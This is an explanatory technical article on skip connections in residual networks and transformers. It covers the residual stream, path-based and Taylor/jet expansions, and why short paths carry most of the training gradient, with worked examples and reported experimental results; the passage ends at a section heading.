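# Skip connections and short paths in residual networks and transformers

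## Residual blocks and the residual stream

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer, or small group of layers, adds its output to its input instead of replacing that input. A signal can therefore reach the output through all of the layers or only some of them. Researchers at Microsoft introduced the design for image recognition in 2015. It has since become a standard part of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. *GHC* (2026), a paper on newer ways of connecting layers, still calls plain residual addition the backbone of such models.

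A layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable weights and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. In a plain network, each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient by working backward from the output, multiplying by one factor for each layer it crosses.

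### The degradation problem

By 2015 the best image-recognition networks had sixteen to thirty layers, and results had improved as networks grew deeper. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) tested whether stacking more layers would keep improving results. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, a plain network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20. On ImageNet, a much larger benchmark with 1,000 classes, a plain 34-layer network misclassified 28.54% of the validation images, compared with 27.94% for an 18-layer one. The deeper networks also did worse on the training images, which rules out overfitting as the cause, since an overfitted network does well on its training data.

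Kaiming He and colleagues called this the degradation problem. It is odd because a deeper network with exactly the shallow network's error is easy to construct by hand, by copying the shallow network's weights and making every additional layer pass its input along unchanged. A solution at least that good therefore exists, but training failed to find it.

Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause. Backpropagation multiplies many factors together, so the gradient can shrink almost to nothing before it reaches the early layers. But their plain networks used batch normalization, which rescales each layer's signals across a batch of examples, and the gradients they measured had not vanished. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly and left the reason open.

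### The residual block

Their remedy changed what a group of layers has to learn. Instead of producing the desired output directly, the layers produce a correction to their input:

y = x + f(x)

Here x is the input, f is the function that the layers compute, and y is the output. This unit is a residual block, and the route that carries x unchanged past the layers is its skip connection. In the 2015 networks, f consisted of two or three layers. If a block should ideally output its input unchanged, training only has to push f toward zero, which He and colleagues expected to be easier than making a stack of nonlinear layers reproduce its input. The addition requires x and f(x) to have the same size. In the few places where the network changes vector size, the skip connection has to pad x with zeros or multiply it by a matrix.

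An ordinary skip connection has no weights, so a plain network and a residual one can have the same depth, the same number of parameters and nearly the same amount of computation. Adding skip connections reversed the ImageNet ordering, giving the 34-layer network a lower error (25.03%) than the 18-layer network (27.88%). Networks of up to 152 layers did better still. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues trained a 1,202-layer network to a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for their best 110-layer network. They attributed that gap to overfitting. They also measured how strongly individual layers responded and found that each layer tended to modify the signal less in deeper residual networks.

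The 2015 block still applied a ReLU after the addition, so the signal on the skip route did not travel entirely unchanged. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved this step inside f. The main route then contains nothing but additions, and a stack of three blocks gives

x₃ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + f₃(x₂)

where x₀ is the input to the stack and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the outputs of the successive blocks. In a plain network the corresponding expression is a long product of matrices with nonlinear functions in between. The sum also helps the gradient. To carry the gradient back across one block, backpropagation multiplies it by 1 + f′(x), where f′ is the derivative of f. The 1 comes from the skip connection and lets the gradient past at full strength however small f′ may be.

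A close relative of the residual block had appeared a few months before it. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, a short report from May of that year, proposed layers with learned gates that regulate how much of the signal passes through untouched. The fuller account in Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), *Training Very Deep Networks*, gives the formula

y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x))

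H is an ordinary layer, and T, the transform gate, produces a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the vector. When T is near 0, the layer copies its input, and when T is near 1, it behaves like a plain layer. On handwritten digits, a 100-layer highway network reached a training result more than a hundred times better than a plain network of similar size. A highway gate can shut the skip route for a given input, whereas a residual block always passes on the whole of x.

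Kaiming He and colleagues compared plain and gated skip connections on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network. Plain skips gave a test error of 6.61%, and the best highway-type gates gave 8.70%. When they gated only the skip route, the error was 12.86% if the gates started half open and 6.91% if they started almost fully open. They explained that a signal that loses a fraction of its strength at every block shrinks exponentially with the number of blocks. Because the skip-only gates could have learned to stay open and match the plain skips, they attributed the higher error to difficulty in training rather than a limit on what the network can express.

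### The transformer layer

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A transformer language model first looks up a vector for each token in the text, called the token's embedding, then passes these vectors, one per position, through a stack of layers. Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). For each position, attention forms a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones, with weights that depend on the content. The MLP is a small network that acts on each position separately.

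Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the layer in four steps. With h for the vectors that enter it, the steps are:

1. a = Attention(Norm(h))
2. h′ = h + a
3. m = MLP(Norm(h′))
4. h″ = h′ + m

Both sublayers are residual blocks, so each transformer layer contains two. Norm denotes normalization, which traditionally subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. In this arrangement, called pre-normalization, Norm acts only on the copy of h that enters the sublayer, while h itself continues unnormalized.

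The original transformer of 2017 normalized after each addition instead, which put an extra operation on the main route. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, showed mathematically that this makes the gradients near the output large at the start of training. Such models need a warm-up, a period in which the training steps start tiny and gradually grow. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-normalization model scored 8.45 without warm-up and about 34 with it on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. Pre-normalization models reached comparable results without warm-up. According to *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), the pre-normalization update is now widely used in large language models.

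After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

### The residual stream

Because every sublayer only adds, a running sum builds up at each token position. For a transformer with 96 layers, the number in GPT-3, the vector at one position just before the final normalization is

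e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₉₆ + m₉₆

where e is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing itself, and each layer "reads" from it by a linear projection and "writes" to it by adding a vector. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. A layer can thus use the output of another layer far below it, without the layers in between having to relay anything.

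The terms in the sum are not independent of one another, because m₅₀ is a function of everything in the stream at the input to the fiftieth MLP. An early layer can therefore affect the prediction both through its own term and by changing later terms. Experiments are needed to determine how much it changes them in a trained model, since the architecture allows a later layer to depend heavily on earlier results or not at all.

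Several designs from the past two years relax the fixed addition, and *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compares the main ones with the ordinary rule. Attention residuals give each block a learned, content-dependent weighting over the embedding and all earlier outputs, whereas ordinary addition gives every term a weight of one. Hyper-connections carry several parallel streams per token and learn how to mix them. One motive for such changes is dilution, as *Multi-Gate Residuals* argues that later layers have trouble picking out a particular early layer's contribution from a long sum. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, report that attention residuals and a constrained form of hyper-connections improve language modelling at scale. Both add memory traffic, and *GHC* notes that extending either design further brings diminishing returns.

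### Paths, deletion and measures of damage

A path is one choice, for every block, between going through it and skipping it, and its length is the number of blocks it goes through. Two blocks in a row compute

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

and there are four paths from x to y. One skips both blocks and has length 0. Two have length 1, since they go through either the first block or the second, and the last goes through both and has length 2. Suppose that the first block doubles its input, the second triples its input, and x is 1. The paths then contribute 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the output is their sum, 12. Real blocks are nonlinear, and the response of f₂ to a sum is in general not the sum of its responses, so the output of a real network does not split so neatly. The four routes exist all the same, and each further block doubles their number.

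Deletion removes a trained block and leaves only its skip connection, so that y = x + f(x) becomes y = x. The network is not retrained afterwards unless stated otherwise. In the example, deleting the second block removes the two paths that go through it and reduces the output from 12 to 3. Residual networks are well suited to this experiment because the layers after the deleted block still receive a vector of the right size that contains everything the earlier blocks added. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) used deletion to test how much image networks depend on single blocks. Later work applied it to language models, deleting either a whole layer or only one of its sublayers.

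The natural measure of damage to an image classifier is its error rate, which can rise as far as that of random guessing, or 90% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Language models need finer measures. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the intact model's probabilities P with the damaged model's probabilities Q by summing P · log(P/Q) over the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next tokens, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A deletion can produce a large KL divergence without raising perplexity, because it may shift many predictions without making them worse on average. Some studies use other measures. For layer skipping, Csordás and colleagues used the plain distance between the two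 lists of probabilities because it made their plots clearer.

### Depth as a number of steps

The effective depth of a network is the number of layers that do substantial dependent work, meaning work that needs the results of earlier layers. A transformer has no loop across its layers, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps it can take before producing a token, but a trained model need not use all of them. Srivastava and colleagues asked whether a trained highway network, whose layers nearly copy their input at the start of training, might be equivalent to a network with far fewer layers. Csordás and colleagues later asked whether language models use their depth to compose features into new computations or to spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. The studies differ in how they measure effective depth.

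There are three main interpretations of what depth does. The first is ensemble averaging, in which many layers do similar work with different errors, and depth helps because the errors partly cancel in the sum. Veit and colleagues proposed this for image networks, and Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. The second is iterative refinement, in which an early layer makes a rough estimate of some features and the layers after it improve that estimate in small steps. This interpretation goes back to Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. The third and oldest is composition, in which later layers compute new things from the results of earlier ones, as when a network detects edges, then shapes, then whole objects.

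## Dividing a network into paths

Ensemble averaging takes its plausibility from the idea that a residual network contains many shallower networks. Veit and colleagues gave this idea a definite form, the unraveled view, by substituting the formula for each block into the formula for the next. For three blocks, with x₀ as the input and x₃ as the output, the steps are:

x₃ = x₂ + f₃(x₂)

x₃ = x₁ + f₂(x₁) + f₃(x₁ + f₂(x₁))

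x₃ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀)) + f₃(x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀)))

The input x₀ appears eight times in the last line, once for each path. The first x₀ skips all three blocks, and the last goes through all three. Each path has a binary code, with a 1 for every block it goes through and a 0 for every block it skips, so 101 is the path through the first and third blocks. With n blocks there are 2ⁿ codes and therefore 2ⁿ paths.

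The formula contains f₁ four times and f₂ twice, but the copies of each function stand for one block with one set of weights. The third block receives a mixture from four paths, and block i receives a mixture from 2ⁱ⁻¹. A plain three-layer network computes f₃(f₂(f₁(x₀))), which has a single path. Following individual neurons divides a plain network into more paths, but they all have the same length.

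### How many paths, and how long

The number of paths of length k is the binomial coefficient n!/(k!(n − k)!), the number of ways to choose k blocks out of n. A network with three blocks has 1, 3, 3 and 1 paths of lengths 0, 1, 2 and 3. The 110-layer network that Veit and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 54 blocks and about 18 quadrillion paths. One path goes through every block, 54 go through a single block, and 1,431 go through two. Path lengths follow the same distribution as the number of heads in 54 tosses of a fair coin. The average length is 27 blocks, and Veit and colleagues calculate that more than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 blocks.

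These figures are calculated from the network's architecture alone, so they are the same before and after training. They also vary with how blocks are counted. GPT-3 has 2⁹⁶ paths if each of its 96 layers is one block, and 2¹⁹² if attention and the MLP count separately. The number of paths of a given length does not show how much of the signal those paths carry.

### Linear blocks: an exact sum

When every block multiplies its input by a fixed number, the contributions of the paths add up exactly to the output. Suppose that x₀ is 1 and that the three blocks have gains of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, so that the first computes x + 0.2x, and so on. The output is 1.2 × 1.1 × 1.3 = 1.716. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term per path:

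| Path length | Codes | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 0.02, 0.06, 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 111 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The same works for vectors when each block multiplies its input by a matrix. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, write such a network as a sum of 2ⁿ paths, one for each subset of its n blocks. Each path is the product of the matrices along it. They note that the size of this product could measure the path's importance across all inputs.

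Short paths contribute most in the table because every extra block multiplies the contribution by a number well below 1. In a network of 54 linear blocks with a gain of 0.1 each, the output is about 172 times the input. The average path length is about five blocks when paths are weighted by contribution and 27 when they are weighted equally. The two averages agree only if every gain is 1.

### Nonlinear blocks: the sum fails

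Real blocks contain ReLUs, normalization and attention, so the network's output can no longer be split exactly into a sum over paths. Let x₀ be 1 again, let the first block add f₁(x₀) = 0.5, and let the second block compute f₂(x) = max(0, x − 1), a ReLU that outputs only the part of its input above 1. The second block receives 1.5 and adds 0.5, so the network's output is 2.

The paths can also be evaluated one at a time. The path that skips the first block passes 1 to the second, and f₂(1) = 0. The path through both blocks passes 0.5 to the second, and f₂(0.5) = 0. The four paths then add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 1.5, which is 0.5 less than the network's output.

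The missing 0.5 arises only when both signals arrive together, and there is no unique way to divide it between them. Removing either signal reduces the second block's contribution from 0.5 to 0. Measuring each signal's effect by removing it alone would therefore attribute 0.5 to each, for a total of 1, twice the block's actual contribution. Evaluating the paths separately can also make the total too large. If the second block added a constant 0.5 whatever its input, as a bias term can do, that constant would be counted twice.

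### A tree of routes, not a sum of networks

The third line of the derivation is still correct for nonlinear blocks because it uses only substitution. It describes an expression tree, a nested formula with 2ⁿ routes from the input to the output. However, the outermost additions join only n + 1 terms, the input and one output per block. Chen and colleagues make this point about the unraveled view, noting that the number of terms that reach the end of the network in a forward pass grows linearly with depth, and that the exponential count applies to gradients.

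Treating the tree as a sum is an easy mistake to make. *The residual expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed treating a transformer as a sum of feedforward paths and a circuit as a small number of those paths. For a single layer, the sum would have four terms: the input, attention applied to the input, the MLP applied to the input, and the MLP applied to attention's output. Joseph Miller replied that this does not follow because the MLP is nonlinear, and the post now includes a note that its math was wrong.

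Miller distinguished the proposal from two accurate descriptions, the unraveled view and the factorized view. The unraveled view separates the paths, but the output need not equal the sum of what each would produce alone. The factorized view is the running sum of component outputs that Elhage and colleagues described. Another commenter in the thread questioned the word "ensemble", because the members of an ensemble should be independent, but removing one path can change what an overlapping path computes.

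Veit and colleagues wrote that residual networks are not strict ensembles. An ordinary ensemble averages the outputs of several complete networks, whereas half the paths in a residual network go through any given block and share its weights. Their evidence for ensemble-like behavior comes from experiments in which they deleted and reordered blocks. The algebra alone does not show this behavior, because it would also hold for a network in which every block depended completely on the one before it.

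The sum of 2ⁿ terms is exact for gradients, even if the blocks are nonlinear, because backpropagation multiplies n factors of the form 1 + f′. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, a later version of the jet paper, that these terms do not correspond to independent paths through the network. Each f′ depends on the input its block received in the full forward pass. In the example above, f₂′ is 1 because the second block received 1.5, but it would be 0 if the block had received only 0.5.

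### The Residual Expansion Theorem

In *On residual network depth*, Dherin and Munn (2025) aim to replace the ensemble analogy with a formula. They consider a stack of blocks that each compute z + λF(z), where the number λ scales F(z). They then separate the output by powers of λ using a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its value and derivatives there.

With two blocks, the second contributes λF₂(z + λF₁(z)). If λ is small, its input is close to z, and

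F₂(z + λF₁(z)) ≈ F₂(z) + λF₂′(z)F₁(z)

Repeating this step for n blocks gives the Residual Expansion Theorem, here to second order:

output = z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + terms in λ³ and higher powers

The first sum runs over all blocks, and the second over all pairs in which block i comes before block j. In the first sum, every block acts on the original z, as if the blocks ran in parallel. In the second, Fⱼ′(z) is the matrix of rates at which block j's output changes with its input near z. Multiplying it by Fᵢ(z) gives the change in block j's output caused by block i's addition.

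The derivative term differs from passing one block's output through the other. Take z = 1, F₁(z) = 0.5 and F₂(x) = x². Passing 0.5 through the second block gives 0.25, but the derivative term is F₂′(1) × 0.5 = 2 × 0.5 = 1. The exact output of this small network is

1 + 1.5λ + λ² + 0.25λ³

Its last term is third-order even though there are only two blocks, because it comes from the curvature of F₂. In a linear network, the power of λ equals the path length, and the theorem reproduces the table above. In a nonlinear network, this equality no longer holds from the third order on, and Dherin and Munn acknowledge that the higher terms are much harder to interpret.

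### Growth with depth, and how to scale it

In a stack of n blocks, the number of terms of order k is at least the number of ways to choose k blocks. A stack of 100 blocks has 100 first-order terms, 4,950 second-order terms and at least 161,700 third-order terms. Dherin and Munn argue that this growth can make the output explode as depth increases, and that it explains why very deep residual networks have relied on normalization layers.

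They address this directly by setting λ = 1/n, which makes the first-order part an average of the block outputs. For 100 blocks, multiplying the number of terms at each order by the matching power of λ gives 1 at first order, about 0.5 at second and about 0.16 at third, and these values barely change in deeper networks. With λ = 1/√n, the values are 10, 49.5 and about 162, and they keep growing with depth.

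These counts give the size of the sum only if the terms are about equally large and point in the same direction. If n terms of similar size point in unrelated directions, their sum is only about √n times as long as one of them, so λ = 1/√n is enough to keep the size of the first-order part roughly constant as n grows.

Dherin and Munn tested the scalings on CIFAR-10, with residual blocks of two convolutional layers each. They trained every configuration with five random seeds and a range of learning rates, and report the best average test accuracy (in percent):

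| Scaling and normalization | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, batch normalization | 90.0 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| λ = 1, none | 85.2 | failed | failed |
| λ = 1/n, none | 87.9 | 87.5 | 81.5 |
| λ = 1/√n, none | 88.0 | 89.0 | 86.8 |

Memory limits forced Dherin and Munn to halve the width of the 1,000-block networks, so the last column reflects a change in width as well as depth. Scaling made deep networks trainable without normalization, as they expected from the theorem. But networks scaled by 1/n, the factor that follows most directly from counting terms, were less accurate than those scaled by 1/√n at every depth. Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n may suppress the higher-order terms too much, and recommend tuning λ around 1/√n.

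The experiment does not distinguish Dherin and Munn's explanation of why scaling works from other explanations. Two earlier normalization-free methods, Fixup and SkipInit, also scale down the blocks. According to Dherin and Munn, the factors in those methods were derived by analyzing the optimizer or by analogy with batch normalization. A separate theory of very deep linear networks also gives a factor of 1/√n. The accuracies also provide little evidence that a larger implicit ensemble performs better. Going from 10 to 100 blocks lowered the normalized network's accuracy by one percentage point and raised the 1/√n network's accuracy by one.

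### What the expansion shows when λ is 1

Ordinary residual networks have λ = 1, where the theorem does not bound the terms it leaves out. In the two-block example, stopping at second order gives 1.16 instead of 1.16025 when λ is 0.1, but 3.5 instead of 3.75 when λ is 1.

The expansion may still describe an ordinary network well if the trained blocks are weak, because a block that barely changes its input behaves like a stronger block with a small λ. He et al. found that individual layers modify the signal less in deeper residual networks, which makes this plausible for image classifiers. Confirming it for a particular network would require measuring both the derivative terms and the higher-order terms. Dherin and Munn report accuracies and a measure of how sharply the whole model responds to its input, but these don't show the relative sizes of the terms.

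They describe greater depth as mathematically equivalent to a larger ensemble. This fits the first-order part, in which the blocks work side by side on the same input. In the second-order part, later blocks respond to what earlier blocks added, which is a form of composition. Setting λ = 1/n does not remove this part. If the derivatives are around 1 in size, it can stay about half as large as the first-order part at any depth. The theorem therefore allows for both ensemble averaging and composition, and their proportions in a trained network have to be measured.

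### Jet expansions

Chen and colleagues developed a method that does not need λ to be small, because it explicitly records what the expansion misses. It uses jets, which are Taylor polynomials cut off at a chosen order k. The jet of f at a center c estimates f(x) from the value and first k derivatives of f at c. At order 0 the estimate is f(c), and at order 1 it is f(c) + f′(c)(x − c).

When a block receives a sum a + b, the method builds one jet centered at a and another at b. It evaluates both at the true input, a + b, and mixes them with weights that are not negative and add up to 1:

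f(a + b) = w₁ · (jet at a) + w₂ · (jet at b) + remainder

Suppose f is a ReLU, a is 2 and b is −0.5. The true output is 1.5. The first-order jet at 2 gives 2 + 1 × (1.5 − 2) = 1.5, and the jet at −0.5 gives 0, so putting all the weight on the first jet leaves no remainder. Chen and colleagues show that suitable weights exist for almost every pair of inputs to a ReLU, but the weights depend on the inputs, so no fixed choice works everywhere.

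That result also relies on the ReLU switching on at zero. The block max(0, x − 1) switches on at 1, as a ReLU with a bias term might. If its input is the sum of 0.9 and 0.6, both centers lie in the flat region and both jets are 0, while the true output is 0.5. The remainder is therefore 0.5 for any choice of weights. Treating the bias as a third input with its own center could repair this case, which shows how much the division depends on the analyst's choices.

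To expand a whole network, an analyst applies the same step to each block in turn, using the terms from earlier blocks as centers for later ones, and then expands the final normalization and unembedding. A two-block network gives four terms from input to output, one for each subset of blocks, plus a remainder. A full expansion of n blocks gives 2ⁿ terms, but an analyst can also pick out a few paths and leave the rest in the remainder. The logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate state directly into token scores, is a special case of order 0.

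The remainder is defined as the true output minus all the weighted jets, so the equation holds however inaccurate the jets are. In a linear network, the remainder is zero at order 1 and above. In a nonlinear network, it may not shrink to zero as the order rises, because a center such as one early layer's output can be far from the sum that the block actually receives. For this reason, Chen and colleagues present jet expansions as ways to rewrite a computation rather than approximate it.

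Chen and colleagues measured the fit of expansions with one term per block or a single center over 100 sentences and three models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. They report cosine similarities between expanded and true logits that mostly lie between 0.85 and 1. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It can be misleading for logits, because adding the same large constant to every logit in both vectors pushes the similarity toward 1 without changing any predicted probability. In some of the tests, Chen and colleagues also chose the weights separately for each input to make the remainder small. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well an expansion with fixed weights, or one with all 2ⁿ paths, would match the model.

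### Extracting n-grams without data

An n-gram table lists short sequences of n tokens with a score for each, so a bi-gram table lists pairs. Chen and colleagues extract such tables from a language model's weights without running it on any text. A path that avoids attention depends only on the current token, so evaluating it for every token in the vocabulary gives a bi-gram table with a score for every possible next token. Adding one attention layer to the path gives tri-grams, in which an earlier token also affects the score.

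For these tables, Chen and colleagues used jets of order 0. An MLP deep in the network then acts on the token's bare embedding, as though the earlier layers had added nothing. This is the same as evaluating f₂(1) in the earlier example when the block really receives 1.5. They accept that the remainder can be large, but argue that a path may still isolate a coherent piece of the computation.

Some of the tables suggested roles for individual MLPs, which were tested by removing the MLP and measuring the change in the relevant logit. In OLMo-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, the path through the third MLP favors adding "-ing" to the current token, but removing that MLP lowered the logit by only 0.58. In Meta's Llama-2-7B, removing the sixth MLP lowered the logit for "-ing" by 14.61, and removing the eighteenth lowered it by 9.69. Removing an MLP disables every path through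 it, so these tests support a role for the MLP but don't show that the extracted path performs that role.

The evidence for attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, is weaker. Chen and colleagues used tri-grams to assign roles to several heads in OLMo-7B's first layer. Removing the head they linked to completing phrases like "for use purposes" changed the relevant logit by −0.0019. The largest of the four changes they list was −0.157, for a head they associate with mathematical text. They suggest that other components may produce the same output, and note that their tri-gram paths left out all the MLPs.

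They also followed the tables through OLMo-7B's training. At first the highest-scoring pairs were nonsense such as "ICUirling", but most were sensible by about step 200,000 of 555,000. The overlap with the final table kept rising long after the training loss had nearly leveled off at around 50,000 steps. The score for "at least" rose early and then fell, while the score for "make sure" was still rising at the end. When they compared Llama-2-7B with versions that Meta had trained further on code, only the code models had programming pairs such as "**kwargs" among their top thousand.

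A final case study concerns toxic language. Meta made Llama-2-7B-chat by training Llama-2-7B further with human feedback. The chat model scores 0 on ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark, compared with 21.25 for the original. Chen and colleagues summed the bi-gram probabilities for a list of toxic word pairs and found that the total was almost the same before the further training (0.03445) as after it (0.03377). They conclude that the training masked the toxic associations rather than erasing them. *Jet Expansions*, the slides for a conference talk by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), gives 0.102 and 0.093 for what appears to be the same measure, a fall of 9% instead of 2%, with no explanation for the different figures.

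Even a fall of 9% is small compared with the change in the benchmark score. But the bi-gram paths contain no attention and at most one MLP, so the index would not detect any change the training made in how the model uses context. The models' behavior better supports masking. With the most provocative prompts, the chat model produced toxic text almost as often as the original (84% of the time versus 88%), while without such provocation the gap was wider (23% versus 38%).

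## Why short paths carry most of the training gradient

A residual network's gradient, unlike its output, is an exact sum of contributions from each path through the network. Researchers can therefore measure how much of the gradient comes from paths of each length.

### The gradient as an exact sum

The Jacobian of block i, written Jᵢ, is the matrix of derivatives of the block's correction fᵢ. The whole block multiplies a small change in its input by I + Jᵢ, where the identity matrix I comes from the skip connection and leaves any vector unchanged. For three blocks, the chain rule gives

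dx₃/dx₀ = (I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁)

and multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each of the eight paths:

I + J₁ + J₂ + J₃ + J₂J₁ + J₃J₁ + J₃J₂ + J₃J₂J₁

The expansion is exact because differentiation replaces every block with a linear map, and linear maps distribute over sums. It holds even for the earlier two-block example with max(0, x − 1), where the paths did not add up to the output. Suppose the first block computes 0.5x. At x₀ = 1 the blocks' derivatives are 0.5 and 1, so the four paths contribute 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.5. These add up to 3, the slope of the network's output.

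Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path*, prove the same result for networks whose skip route applies a simple operation of its own, such as a ReLU after the addition. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, groups the terms by path length. A network with 48 blocks has about 281 trillion paths, but adding one block at a time avoids listing them. Let Sₖ(m) be the sum over all paths that go through exactly k of the first m blocks. Each such path either skips block m or goes through it, so

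Sₖ(m) = Sₖ(m − 1) + Jₘ · Sₖ₋₁(m − 1)

Everett added up the groups and compared the total with the derivative from ordinary automatic differentiation. The two agreed to about one part in 10¹⁵.

### How much gradient each path length carries

Veit and colleagues measured the gradient along single paths in their trained 54-block network. They ran a batch of images forward through the whole network, then chose k blocks at random for the backward pass. The gradient went only through f in those k blocks and only through the skip connection in the others. They recorded the gradient's magnitude at the input and repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each k. The magnitude fell roughly exponentially as k increased.

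A long path therefore carries very little gradient, but there are many more paths of medium length than short ones. A network of ten blocks illustrates how the two effects combine. Suppose that each block on a path reduces the gradient to a quarter:

| Path length | Number of paths | Gradient per path | Total if all point the same way | Total if directions are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
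| 1 | 10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.0625 | 2.81 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.0156 | 1.88 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 210 | 0.0039 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0010 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Paths of length 5 are the most common, but paths of lengths 1 to 3 account for 77% of the total in the fourth column while making up only 17% of the paths. Lengths 6 to 10 together add about 0.06.

Veit and colleagues calculated the product in the fourth column using the magnitudes they measured. Almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers at two layers per block. Those paths make up 0.45% of all paths. The range would be nearly the same if each block multiplied the gradient by a constant factor of a quarter. In a network of 54 blocks, the product would then peak at 10 and 11 blocks, and more than 95% of the total would lie between 5 and 17.

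However, magnitudes add up this way only if the gradients from different paths point in the same direction. Gradients in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their total grows only as the square root of their number, as in the last column. For 54 blocks and a factor of a quarter, this moves the peak from 10 or 11 blocks to 3. The range of 5 to 17 therefore assumes that the gradients align, which Veit and colleagues did not test.

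Everett avoided the assumption by adding the matrices for each path length before measuring the size of the sum. In an untrained network of 48 MLP blocks with pre-normalization, the sum was largest for paths through three blocks. Multiplying every f by 1/√48 moved the peak to the path that skips every block. These results don't establish the length of the dominant paths in a trained image classifier, but cancellation between the matrices would make those paths shorter than Veit and colleagues estimated.

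### Training with only the short paths

If long paths contribute little, a network should train about as well without them. Veit and colleagues tested this by retraining their network, keeping 23 randomly chosen blocks in each batch and reducing the other 31 to their skip connections. Path lengths in a 23-block network center on 11.5, close to the middle of the range they had found. The retrained network had an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, and the difference was not statistically significant.

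Training evidently does not need gradients that cross more than 23 blocks. But a 23-block network would not necessarily do as well, because each block takes part in about 43% of the batches, so training adjusts all 54 over time, and all 54 work together at test time. The procedure also shortens the forward pass. While a block learns, any given earlier block is absent more than half the time. Unlike ordinary training, this discourages the block from relying on any one earlier block.

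Dropping blocks can also improve a network for reasons unrelated to path length. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, had already proposed it as a training method. In stochastic depth, block ℓ out of L stays active in a given batch with probability

1 − (ℓ/L)(1 − p)

where p is the probability for the last block. With p = 0.5, the first block is almost always active, the last is active half the time, and on average about 40 of 54 blocks are active. Huang and colleagues favored the early blocks because later ones use the low-level features they extract. At test time every block runs, with its f multiplied by its probability of having been active, so that its average contribution matches training.

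Stochastic depth reduced the CIFAR-10 error of a 110-layer network from 6.41% to 5.25% and saved about a quarter of the training time. A network with more than 1,200 layers reached 4.91%, whereas He and colleagues had obtained 7.93% at that depth with ordinary training. On ImageNet the method brought no gain, with an error of 21.98% compared with 21.78% for ordinary training. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvements to stronger gradients in the early layers and an implicit ensemble of 2ᴸ networks that share weights. Since dropping blocks can lower the error by more than a percentage point, the tie in the experiment by Veit and colleagues may have occurred because random dropping helped the network while losing the long paths hurt it.

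Fagnou and colleagues offer a cleaner test, because their method keeps the whole forward pass and shortens only the paths the gradient takes. It first gives every block the gradient at the network's final output, as though only skip connections lay in between. Each iteration then sends the current estimates back through all the blocks in parallel, which adds the paths that are one block longer. After k iterations, the estimate contains every path through at most k later blocks. They designed the method to speed up training, since ordinary backpropagation handles the blocks one after another.

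For a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, four iterations were enough to match ordinary backpropagation. With no iterations, networks still reached about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Paths of at most four blocks are shorter than those Veit and colleagues called effective, so this result also supports a lower estimate of effective path length. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because Veit and colleagues measured gradients across all 54 blocks, while a block halfway up the network has only about 27 above it.

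### Why blocks start close to the identity
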